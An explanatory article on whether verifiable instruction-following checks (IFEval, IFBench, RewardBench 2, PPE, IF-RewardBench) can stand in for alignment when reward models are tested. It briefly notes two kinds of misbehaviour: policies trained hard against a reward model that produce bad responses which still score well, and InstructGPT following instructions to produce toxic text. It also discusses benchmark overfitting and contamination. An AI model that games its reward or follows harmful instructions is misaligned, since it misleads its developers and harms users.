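# Verifiable instruction following as a stand-in for alignment in reward model evaluation

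## Reward models and the difficulty of testing them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models to choose among a language model's responses and to train that language model further. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

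Much of a policy's behavior depends on the reward model used to train it, so developers want to test reward models before using them. Many of their tests use verifiable constraints, which are conditions on a response that a short program can check, such as "at most 100 words" or a required keyword. A reward model does well on these tests if it gives higher scores to responses that meet the constraints, and people often treat a good result as evidence of alignment. Alignment here means behavior that fits what people want and should get, including honesty, avoidance of harm and good judgment as well as doing what the user asks. Meeting a word limit is a small part of that. Whether it can stand in for the rest depends on what a reward model learns, and its appeal as a substitute depends on how hard reward models are to test in other ways.

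### From pairs of responses to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to "explain my lease to me", so developers collect comparisons. A person, or a language model acting as judge, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gathered such comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

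The reward model itself usually begins as a language model. Developers take off the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with the labelers' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

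$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own.

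Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeler's choice. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Over many thousands of pairs, training widens the gap between scores where the model agrees with the labelers and shrinks or reverses it where the model disagrees.

The label on a pair of responses records which one won, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if a large share of the winning responses happen to be detailed or politely worded, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where neither matters. Two reward models could thus fit the same pairs about equally well but reward different things. A tester has to work out from the scores alone which qualities a model rewards.

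### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's examples, four responses have rewards of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so best-of-4 returns the second. If those scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the 0.2 difference between the second and third responses would mean only a 55% chance that a judge prefers the second, yet best-of-4 would always return it. When the top candidates score this close together, a small bonus for polite wording is enough to determine which one the user sees.

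In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each reward with a forecast from an additional trained model and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits the additional model and compares each reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The reward is only a proxy for response quality, so a policy trained hard enough against it can produce bad responses that score well.

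The remaining use of reward models is to label preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under a frozen copy of the starting policy. DPO needs no reward model while it runs, but a reward model can select the pairs beforehand. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used reward models this way in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this family of methods.) They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, took the top-scoring response as the chosen one, and drew the rejected one at random from the lower-ranked responses.

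### Following instructions and following intent

Ouyang and colleagues observed that training a model to predict the next word of a web page does not train it to do what a user asks. They wanted models to act in accordance with the user's intentions, both explicit (following instructions) and implicit (staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful output). For their purposes, a model was aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless.

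A single training signal, the labelers' preference, had to cover all of this. For evaluation, the labelers also answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether a response satisfied the constraint in the instruction, made up facts, or gave harmful advice. InstructGPT improved on several of these measures at once. It followed constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than its predecessor, GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Results like these made it natural to think of instruction following and alignment as a single quality.

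The same paper has evidence against that. When the researchers explicitly prompted for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. They wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they follow the user's instruction even when doing so could cause harm. This is partly because, under the labeling rules, labelers prioritized helpfulness during training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

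### No answer key

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", the question of which poem is better has no factual answer, and much real use is closer to the poem request. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

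An obvious test is to hold back some human comparisons and count how often the reward model scores the labeler's chosen response higher. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, their reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labelers who had supplied training data and 69.6% of the choices of labelers who had not. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Whether 72.4% is a good score depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs, which the agreement rate does not reveal. If labelers split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the others, no model could do better than about 73%, and this one is close to the best possible score. If every pair instead draws the same modest amount of dissent, a model that always picked the majority's choice would reach about 84%, and 72.4% falls well short. Collecting several labels on each pair would help distinguish these cases,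 but most of the comparisons had a single labeler to save money.

One solution is to test reward models only on questions where the right answer doesn't depend on taste. In a direct test, the reward model must rank responses whose correct order the tester already knows. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large test of this kind. Most of its items pair a prompt with four responses, exactly one of which is right, and the reward model passes if it gives that response the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of these items. Depending on the item, the right response may be the one with the correct mathematical answer, the one without factual errors, or the one that a program confirms satisfies a constraint.

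Testing a reward model against an answer key measures whether it recognizes correct responses, but not necessarily how well it judges the goldfish poems. Frick and colleagues built part of their benchmark on answer keys, assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. They then found that accuracy on real human votes predicted the success of trained policies better than their correctness measures did. They explained this by noting that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align.

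### The slow way to find out

A downstream test examines the responses a reward model selected, or the policy it helped to train, rather than how it ranks responses. Frick and colleagues consider this the ultimate test, since a developer cares about a reward model only for the language model that results. They also call it "prohibitively expensive", and could afford to test only nine reward models. Each one labeled pairs for DPO training of the same starting policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The nine resulting policies, along with some unmodified models, then went onto Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses and vote. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

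The starting policy had a rating of 1178, and the trained policies ended up with ratings between 1172 and 1216. Four of the nine reward models, all of them popular or highly ranked at the time, produced policies rated below the starting policy, though the differences were small enough to be noise. Even an experiment of this size could not show whether those four had made the policy worse or had no effect.

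Malik and colleagues report how much computing time direct and downstream tests of reward models take. Running their benchmark, a direct test, on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes. Each of their 17 downstream PPO runs took two days on 16 graphics processors, or 768 processor-hours. Scoring the more than 160 reward models in their study took about 30 processor-hours. A single downstream run thus used about 25 times as much computing time as all the direct tests combined, a difference that matters greatly when choosing a benchmark.

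The expense would be easier to accept if it bought a clear verdict on the reward model. It buys a verdict on a combination. Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained make the point:

| | Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test (RewardBench 2) | 72.9 | 49.8 |
| Downstream: best-of-16 selection | 56.4 | 48.0 |
| Downstream: policy after PPO | 54.5 | 60.2 |

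The policy in both downstream tests was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose average before PPO training was 54.1. The best-of-16 and PPO averages come from different sets of tasks, so they should be compared only within a row. The Llama-based reward model scored much higher on the direct test and was better at selecting responses, yet PPO training with it produced almost no gain. Malik and colleagues attributed this mainly to a mismatch in lineage, since the other reward model was developed from the same model as the policy.

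RewardBench 2 reports a strong correlation, 0.87, between benchmark score and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. For PPO, it concludes that a good benchmark score is a prerequisite but "not sufficient". Even "prerequisite" may be too strong, because among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, all those scoring 49.8 or higher led to about the same result, and only those scoring 42 or below did clearly worse. It seems that a reward model can only be called good for a particular use and with a particular policy.

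### The chain of inference

Constraint checks ease both difficulties by providing a direct test with an answer key and a downstream test that takes almost no effort to grade. This is why both research groups used IFEval, a 2023 set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. Getting from such a check to a claim about alignment takes several steps, for example with the prompt "Explain the side effects of this drug in at most 100 words."

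1. A program counts 94 words in the response and returns a pass.
2. The response therefore followed the instruction.
3. A reward model that scores this response above one of 130 words is therefore a good reward model.
4. A policy selected or trained with that reward model is therefore aligned.

Each "therefore" needs an assumption that the program does not check. The 94 words might describe a different drug. A reward model that ranks responses reliably on length might not do so on medical accuracy, where no program supplies the correct order. It might also work with one policy and fail with another. A policy that does exactly what users ask is aligned only if users ask for what people should get. That last assumption fails for InstructGPT, which produced toxic text when instructed to.

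## How a program checks whether an instruction was followed

Counting the 94 words in the drug example takes only a few lines of code. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval, the most popular benchmark of such checks, because they were dissatisfied with the other ways of grading. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a second group may reach different verdicts. A language model that grades another may be wrong. The researchers therefore kept only instructions that a simple program can verify, such as "Write 450 to 500 words", which rules out "Write with a funny tone" because readers differ on what is funny.

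### Twenty-five constraint types

Each IFEval prompt combines a request, such as writing a blog post about sleep, with one to three verifiable constraints. The 25 types of constraint cover keywords, length, language, capital letters, punctuation, opening and closing phrases, and formats such as bullet points or JSON (a notation for structured data). Most types have blanks to fill in, such as the N in "answer with at most N words", so one type can yield many constraints.

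Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by appending randomly chosen constraints to a set of base requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The benchmark has 541 prompts. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an average of 1.54 constraints per prompt, which makes about 830 in all.

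For every constraint, the benchmark stores the type and the values that fill the blanks. A prompt that asks for at least 400 words comes with the settings "at least" and "400". The verifier, the program that checks one constraint, receives the response and these settings. It does not read the prompt. Simple verifiers for a word limit and a keyword count could look like this:

```
at_most_words(response, limit):
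    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    if number of words <= limit: return PASS
    otherwise: return FAIL

keyword_at_least(response, keyword, minimum):
    count = 0
    for each word in response, ignoring case and punctuation:
        if word equals keyword: add 1 to count
    if count >= minimum: return PASS
    otherwise: return FAIL
```

Even programs this short depend on choices that the prompt doesn't specify, and a user might choose differently. The word counter counts "well-known" as one word, but it would count two if it split words at hyphens. The keyword counter counts "lease" but not "leases".

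The program checks only whether the response meets the stated constraint. One example prompt in the IFEval paper is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The response names John Gamgee, but any other name would also have passed.

### Four accuracy measures

Strict accuracy is measured by running the verifier on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail responses that most people would accept. Suppose the prompt requires an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last sentence in bold. Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, marks bold type with asterisks, so the ending no longer matches and the verifier fails the email.

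Loose accuracy runs the verifier on several versions of the response and counts a pass if any version passes. The possible edits are removing bold and italic marks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Each edit can be used or skipped, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the untouched response. Loose scoring therefore passes some responses that don't follow the instruction. For example, a 104-word response to a 100-word limit passes if its last line has at least four words. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

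Either kind of verdict can be totaled by prompt or by instruction. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response passes every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints passed, whichever prompt they belong to. Take three prompts:

| Prompt | Constraints | Constraints passed | Counts as a passed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes |
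| B | 2 | 1 | no |
| C | 3 | 3 | yes |

The model passes two of three prompts, for a prompt-level accuracy of 66.7%. It passes five of six constraints, for an instruction-level accuracy of 83.3%. The model meets one of Prompt B's two constraints, which counts toward instruction-level accuracy but not prompt-level accuracy.

The choice makes a visible difference in practice. These are the results that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model:

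| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

The IFEval score for PaLM 2 S could be 43% or 59%, depending on the measure. Many published comparisons give a single number without identifying the measure.

### Saturation and the move to IFBench

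By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill of following constraints. One reason to suspect this is that the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes training data made by combining instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

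To test the suspicion, the researchers built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. Some are plausible requests, such as a list with a particular separator. Others are closer to puzzles, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, or keeping "a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences". The custom constraints are complete small tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7. For the other six categories, the researchers attached one or two constraints to an unpublished prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and human annotators checked that the prompt and constraints fit together. The paper reports 300 prompts, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page lists 294.

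IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraints are in the same message, as in IFEval. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains a request and a response to it, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tulu 3 8B dropped from 82.4 to 28.9, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they do well on the constraints they were trained on and poorly on others.

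The drop alone doesn't establish this, because the researchers also set out to include challenging constraints. Even a model with no special training for IFEval would presumably do worse on prime-length words than on a word limit. A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence, since it holds the test fixed. The researchers trained copies of a model on the same constraint types but with different ranges of numbers. For example, one copy might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Copies trained outside the tested range consistently scored lower on IFEval than copies whose training had included it. So training on one range of a constraint does not fully carry over even to another range of the same constraint.

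In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in finished models. They wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt: three with new wording, three with an extra constraint that the verifier doesn't check, and three with a changed constraint or task. A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on the sets of ten.

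Part of that fall is expected, because a model that passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time would pass ten in a row only 66% of the time. GPT-5 was more consistent than that. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 92.1% on single prompts. When Dong and colleagues drew ten responses to the same prompt, all ten passed on 85.6% of prompts. With ten related prompts, the figure was 71.0%. Random variation between responses can't account for this difference of about 15 points. Some of it may still reflect difficulty, because a prompt asking for "at least 400 words" can have a related prompt asking for "around 450 words", which leaves less room for error.

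### Scores in late 2026

Top scores on IFEval are close to the maximum. LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores, tracks 151 models on it, and the highest score is 96.8, from October 2026. The entry does not include which of the four measures this score is for.

The top scores on IFBench rose from below 50% to above 80% in about a year and a half. In November 2026, the highest score on the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that runs the benchmark itself, was 83.3%. Two model reports from the same autumn cover smaller systems. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) is from Meta, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a model for fast conversation.

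| Model | IFBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (Medium) | 83.3 | Artificial Analysis |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 77.0 | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.0 | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.8 | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 63.8 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 60.1 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |
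| Qwen3.5 4B | 58.9 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.8 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |

With about 300 prompts, one percentage point is three prompts, so the order of models with similar scores in this table means little. The larger gaps are real but hard to interpret. Gemma 4 E4B trails Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 17 points on IFBench, but in the same report Gemma beats Nemotron on all five conversation tests, all four tool-use tests, and IHEval, which tests which instruction a model obeys when two conflict. A model can apparently do well on IFBench while being worse at most other things a chat assistant does.

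Like IFEval, IFBench may be becoming a less reliable test. Its constraints and verifiers have been public since 2025, so anyone can write training prompts around them. The Muse Glimmer team screened its benchmarks for contamination, which usually means test items leaking into the training data. Such a screen can find copied prompts but would not necessarily catch new prompts built on the same 58 constraint types.

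### What the check does well

A word counter gives the same result every time it runs on the same response, no matter who runs the code, whereas the InstructGPT labelers often disagreed with one another. Its result also doesn't depend on a grader's preference for long or polite answers.

The check is also cheap because it requires no human labor or second language model. The main expense is generating the responses. On Artificial Analysis' page, the least expensive models cost less than a cent per IFBench prompt.

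A program is the best available way to check counts and format. It will find every letter "o" in a long essay. Because each type of constraint has its own verifier, a developer can also see which types a model fails to follow, which a single preference score would hide. Across six models that Dong and colleagues examined in detail, the average pass rate was 99% for adding a title and 74% for using a letter a specified number of times.

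These advantages hold only for constraints that a program can check, which are not always the ones users care about. Purpura and colleagues object to constraints such as a required number of words in all capitals, which are easy to measure but rarely matter in real applications. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their own constraints might seem "unnatural or contrived". Benchmarks that grade by rubric, a list of written criteria, cover more of what users ask for but lack the exactness of a program's check.

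### Where the program errs

A verifier applies its rule without error, but the rule may not capture the instruction well. For example, a program that counts a sentence at every period finds four sentences in "Dr. Lee left at 5 p.m. on Monday." A better program keeps a list of abbreviations, but it still fails on any missing from the list.

Formatting marks cause similar errors at the start or end of a response. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that puts up to 20 instructions in one prompt, a verifier wrongly counted the line of symbols that opens a code block as a short title. Loose scoring helps with stray asterisks and unwanted first lines, but it covers only variations its designers anticipated.

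Checks written for English can fail in other languages. Written Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the word counter shown earlier could count a whole paragraph as one word and pass it under any word limit. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *MM-IFEval-Pro* that English verifiers are inadequate for constraints like these when the prompts are translated. Their Chinese verifiers count characters instead of words and use Chinese punctuation to split text into sentences. Constraints on capital letters apply only to English, since Chinese has no capitals.

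Sometimes the program works correctly but the test item is wrong. Dong and colleagues found and corrected several errors in IFEval. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the stored settings specified fewer than six, so a response that followed the prompt would fail. Another prompt asked the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. A third required at least four "#" symbols, but the error there was in the program, which could count only the letters a to z.

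Audits estimate how often verifiers err by having people grade the same responses by hand. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, compared 100 automatic verdicts with human ones and found that 92 agreed. In the other eight, the program failed a response that the human passed. One of these responses had the required number of connecting words, but the program's word list was missing some of them. *CAPITU* concludes that its scores are lower bounds on true performance. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because finding no wrong passes in 53 cases is compatible with a true rate of wrong passes of up to about 5%.

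The audit in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* was more favorable. After its designers fixed the code-block error, 18 of 19 verifiers matched the human labels exactly, on samples of 15 to 31 responses each. The exception, which checked whether a response named at least two sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses. Simple rules are weakest when a check requires some understanding of the text, as recognizing a named source does.

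*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs that check mathematical answers also err mostly by failing correct ones, often because of formatting. Such errors lower the average score, possibly more for some models than for others. A model that habitually writes in bold or opens with a heading will lose more points than one that writes plain text, even if both follow instructions equally well.

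These mistakes matter most for high-scoring models. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, failing 22 of 541 prompts. In the *CAPITU* audit, eight of the 47 failures, or about one in six, were the program's mistake. At that rate, roughly four of GPT-5's failures would really be passes. Correcting them would raise its score by 0.7 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between leading models.

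## Testing a reward model on responses a program has already checked

A verifier's results can also be used to test a reward model. The tester samples several responses to a prompt with a verifiable constraint and runs the verifier on each. The reward model then scores the same responses without access to the results. It gets a pair right if it scores the response that passed higher than the one that failed. Nobody has to decide which response is better, so a tester can easily produce thousands of labeled pairs.

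Verifier mistakes become mistakes in the answer key, but their effect on scores is limited. At the error rate in the *CAPITU* audit, about 17% of test pairs would contain two passing responses. A perfect reward model would get half of those right by luck, so it would still score about 91%. The reward models tested this way score far lower.

### Thirty-two responses to each prompt

Frick and colleagues used IFEval as one of five answer keys in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They drew 500 IFEval prompts at random and sampled 32 responses to each prompt from each of four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini). They also began every prompt with "It is extremely important that you follow all instructions exactly," which made the importance of the constraints explicit in the reward model's input.

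The test keeps a prompt only if between 10% and 90% of its responses pass the verifiers, which means 4 to 28 of the 32 responses. If all 32 pass or all fail, every choice is equally good, so the prompt can't be used to measure how well the reward model chooses. The test uses 128 of the remaining prompts for each language model, for a total of 512 prompts and 16,384 responses.

Pairwise accuracy, the simplest of their measures, is how often the reward model scores a passing response above a failing one, so random guessing would give 50%. They drew five such pairs for each prompt.

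A best-of-K curve is closer to how developers use reward models. It plots how often the response with the highest reward passes when the reward model chooses among K responses:

$$B(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\right)\right]$$

Here $S_K$ is a random set of K responses to one prompt, $\hat{R}(s)$ is the reward for response $s$, and $g$ is 1 if the verifier passes the response and 0 if it doesn't. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible sets. Suppose 8 of the 32 responses to a prompt pass. With K = 1 there is only one response to pick, so B(1) is 25%. A random set of four contains at least one passing response about 70% of the time, so a perfect reward model would reach that rate at K = 4, while one that scored at random would stay at 25%. At K = 32 the perfect reward model reaches 100%.

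Real curves can also fall as K grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a passing response but also more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues therefore record both the curve's highest point and its value at K = 32. They also average the squared gap between the reward model's choice and the best available response. Since $g$ is always 0 or 1, that average is how often the set contained a passing response but the reward model picked a failing one.

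Their remaining measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing response scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so random scoring would give about 0.5. They rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, then pool the responses from all prompts. A reward model therefore does well only if passing responses score higher than failing ones across different prompts as well as within the same prompt.

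These are some of the results on IFEval:

| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-K score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.64 | 0.658 | 0.605 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.63 | 0.623 | 0.587 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.62 | 0.633 | 0.594 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.639 | 0.586 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.58 | 0.601 | 0.573 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.54 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
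| NaiveVerbosityModel | 0.52 | 0.539 | 0.511 |

The last row is a baseline that prefers longer responses. The nine reward models that Frick and colleagues later used for training had pairwise accuracies between 0.54 and 0.64, so the weakest of them did little better than this baseline. All nine did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, with accuracies from 0.63 to 0.79. Size didn't help much, since a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than one with 340 billion. Language models prompted as judges were no better at the time, and the best of them, Claude 3.5, scored 0.58.

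The small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. With 2,560 pairs from 512 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of one to two percentage points, depending on how similar the five pairs from one prompt are. InternLM2-7B-Reward is clearly better than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at this task, but not clearly better than Athene-RM-70B.

An accuracy of 62% implies that passing the constraint has a weak effect on the score. If the rewards for one prompt's responses follow a bell curve, and passing the constraint moves the curve up, this accuracy corresponds to a shift of about 0.43 standard deviations of the scores among responses with the same verdict. Other differences between responses, such as wording and detail, together affect the reward more than whether the response did what the prompt called "extremely important".

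Some of those errors may be defensible. Suppose a prompt sets a 100-word limit, and one response gives a full answer in 105 words while another gives a thin one in 95. PPE counts a preference for the full answer as a mistake, though some users would share it. Frick and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the passing response in each pair was otherwise as good as the failing one.

### One passing response and three failing ones

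Malik and colleagues included such a check in the Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) part of RewardBench 2. The 160 Precise IF prompts each combine an unpublished user request with a constraint from IFBench's list, as IFBench's own prompts do. The researchers sampled responses from five strong 2024 models, ran the verifiers on them, and built sets of one passing and three failing responses. They then read each set to make sure that meeting the constraint had not made the passing response worse in other ways.

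One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses trace the term to the Greek *politikos* in nearly the same words. Only one passes, because the other three leave some sentences without an emoji.

All four responses come from the same language model, which keeps their quality about equal and makes the constraint the main difference between them. If the passing response came from a weak model and the failing ones from a strong model, a reward model could reasonably prefer a good answer that missed the constraint. Malik and colleagues write that it isn't clear in advance which of the two should score higher. They also dropped the strictest word-level constraints, which tended to make the answers worse.

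Using one model to write all the responses also avoids a source of bias. In a separate experiment on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they were built on. If the responses came from several models, this preference would raise a Llama-based reward model's score when Llama had written the passing response and lower it when Llama had written a failing one.

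The control also limits what the score can show. A high score on Precise IF shows that a reward model can detect a missed constraint when the responses are otherwise about equal. In best-of-N selection, responses often differ in accuracy or clarity too, and Precise IF by design doesn't test how the reward model weighs those differences against the constraint.

The Precise IF scores that Malik and colleagues reported in 2025 were low. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 66.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.9%. Of the 21 leading models they listed, 13 scored between 35% and 47%, and Precise IF was the lowest of the benchmark's six scores for every model.

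A score near 40% on sets of four is closer to PPE's results than it looks. Under the bell-curve assumption, the shift that gives 62% on pairs gives about 37% on sets of four, because the passing response has to beat three others. However, individual reward models can compare differently on the two tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was near the bottom in PPE, seven points behind its Llama-based sibling, but on Precise IF the two scored 40.3% and 42.5%.

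With 160 prompts, a difference of that size is noise. The standard error of a score near 40% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{160}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 48%. That is clearly above the 25% expected by chance, but it covers most of the 21 models. The gap between the top two amounts to seven prompts.

Newer language models do considerably better on Precise IF. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a later group of judge models, which are language models prompted to grade or compare responses. Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4% and GPT-5 mini 71.3%. The Skywork reward model scored 64.4% in the same run, close to its original result.

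### Constraints that only people can check

PPE and Precise IF contain only constraints for which someone has written a verifier. Wen and colleagues wanted a test that also covers tone, content and suitability for a situation, so they relied mostly on human labels. Their benchmark has 842 instructions: 393 single messages, 202 conversations with several turns, and 247 with a system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the conversation. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average.

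The initial pool of about 24,600 instructions came from users, 14 existing benchmarks and a language model. After filtering, a language model split each remaining instruction into a checklist of constraints, and people corrected the checklists. One language model then wrote eight responses to each instruction, for the same reason as in Precise IF. Two annotators independently marked which constraints each response met, and a third person checked their work. Where a benchmark supplied a verifier, its result replaced the human label. The two annotators agreed on 92% of judgments before any discussion.

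A checklist doesn't always show which of two responses is better. Suppose three responses to the drug question have these labels:

| Response | At most 100 words | Names the most common side effect | Reassuring tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | missed |
| B | met | missed | missed |
| C | missed | missed | met |

Response A meets every constraint that B meets and one more, so A is better than B. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Response A also meets more constraints than C, but C has the reassuring tone that A lacks. Ranking A above C would mean deciding that a word limit and a side effect together matter more than tone. Wen and colleagues avoid that decision by recording a preference only where one response dominates the other.

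The result for each instruction is a preference graph, with responses as points and preferences as arrows. Reviewers removed arrows that seemed doubtful, for example where the losing response was better written, and kept 71.2% of all the arrows. The finished benchmark has about 9,100 preferences among 6,011 responses.

The score is a Kendall correlation between the model's ranking and the graph. If there are no ties, it is

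$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. The benchmark uses a version that adjusts for ties. Without ties, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.2 would mean 60%.

### With and without the checklist

Wen and colleagues report results for two tasks, and comparing results across them is misleading. In constraint assessment, the judge model receives the checklist and marks each constraint as met or missed, and the response's score is the share of constraints met. In overall assessment, the model gets no checklist and has to find the constraints in the instruction. Reward models can take part only in this second task. A conventional reward model gives each response one score, while judge models compare every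 pair of responses, up to 28 comparisons per instruction.

| | Constraint assessment | Overall assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not possible | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | not possible | 0.124 |
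| InternLM2-20B-Reward | not possible | 0.040 |

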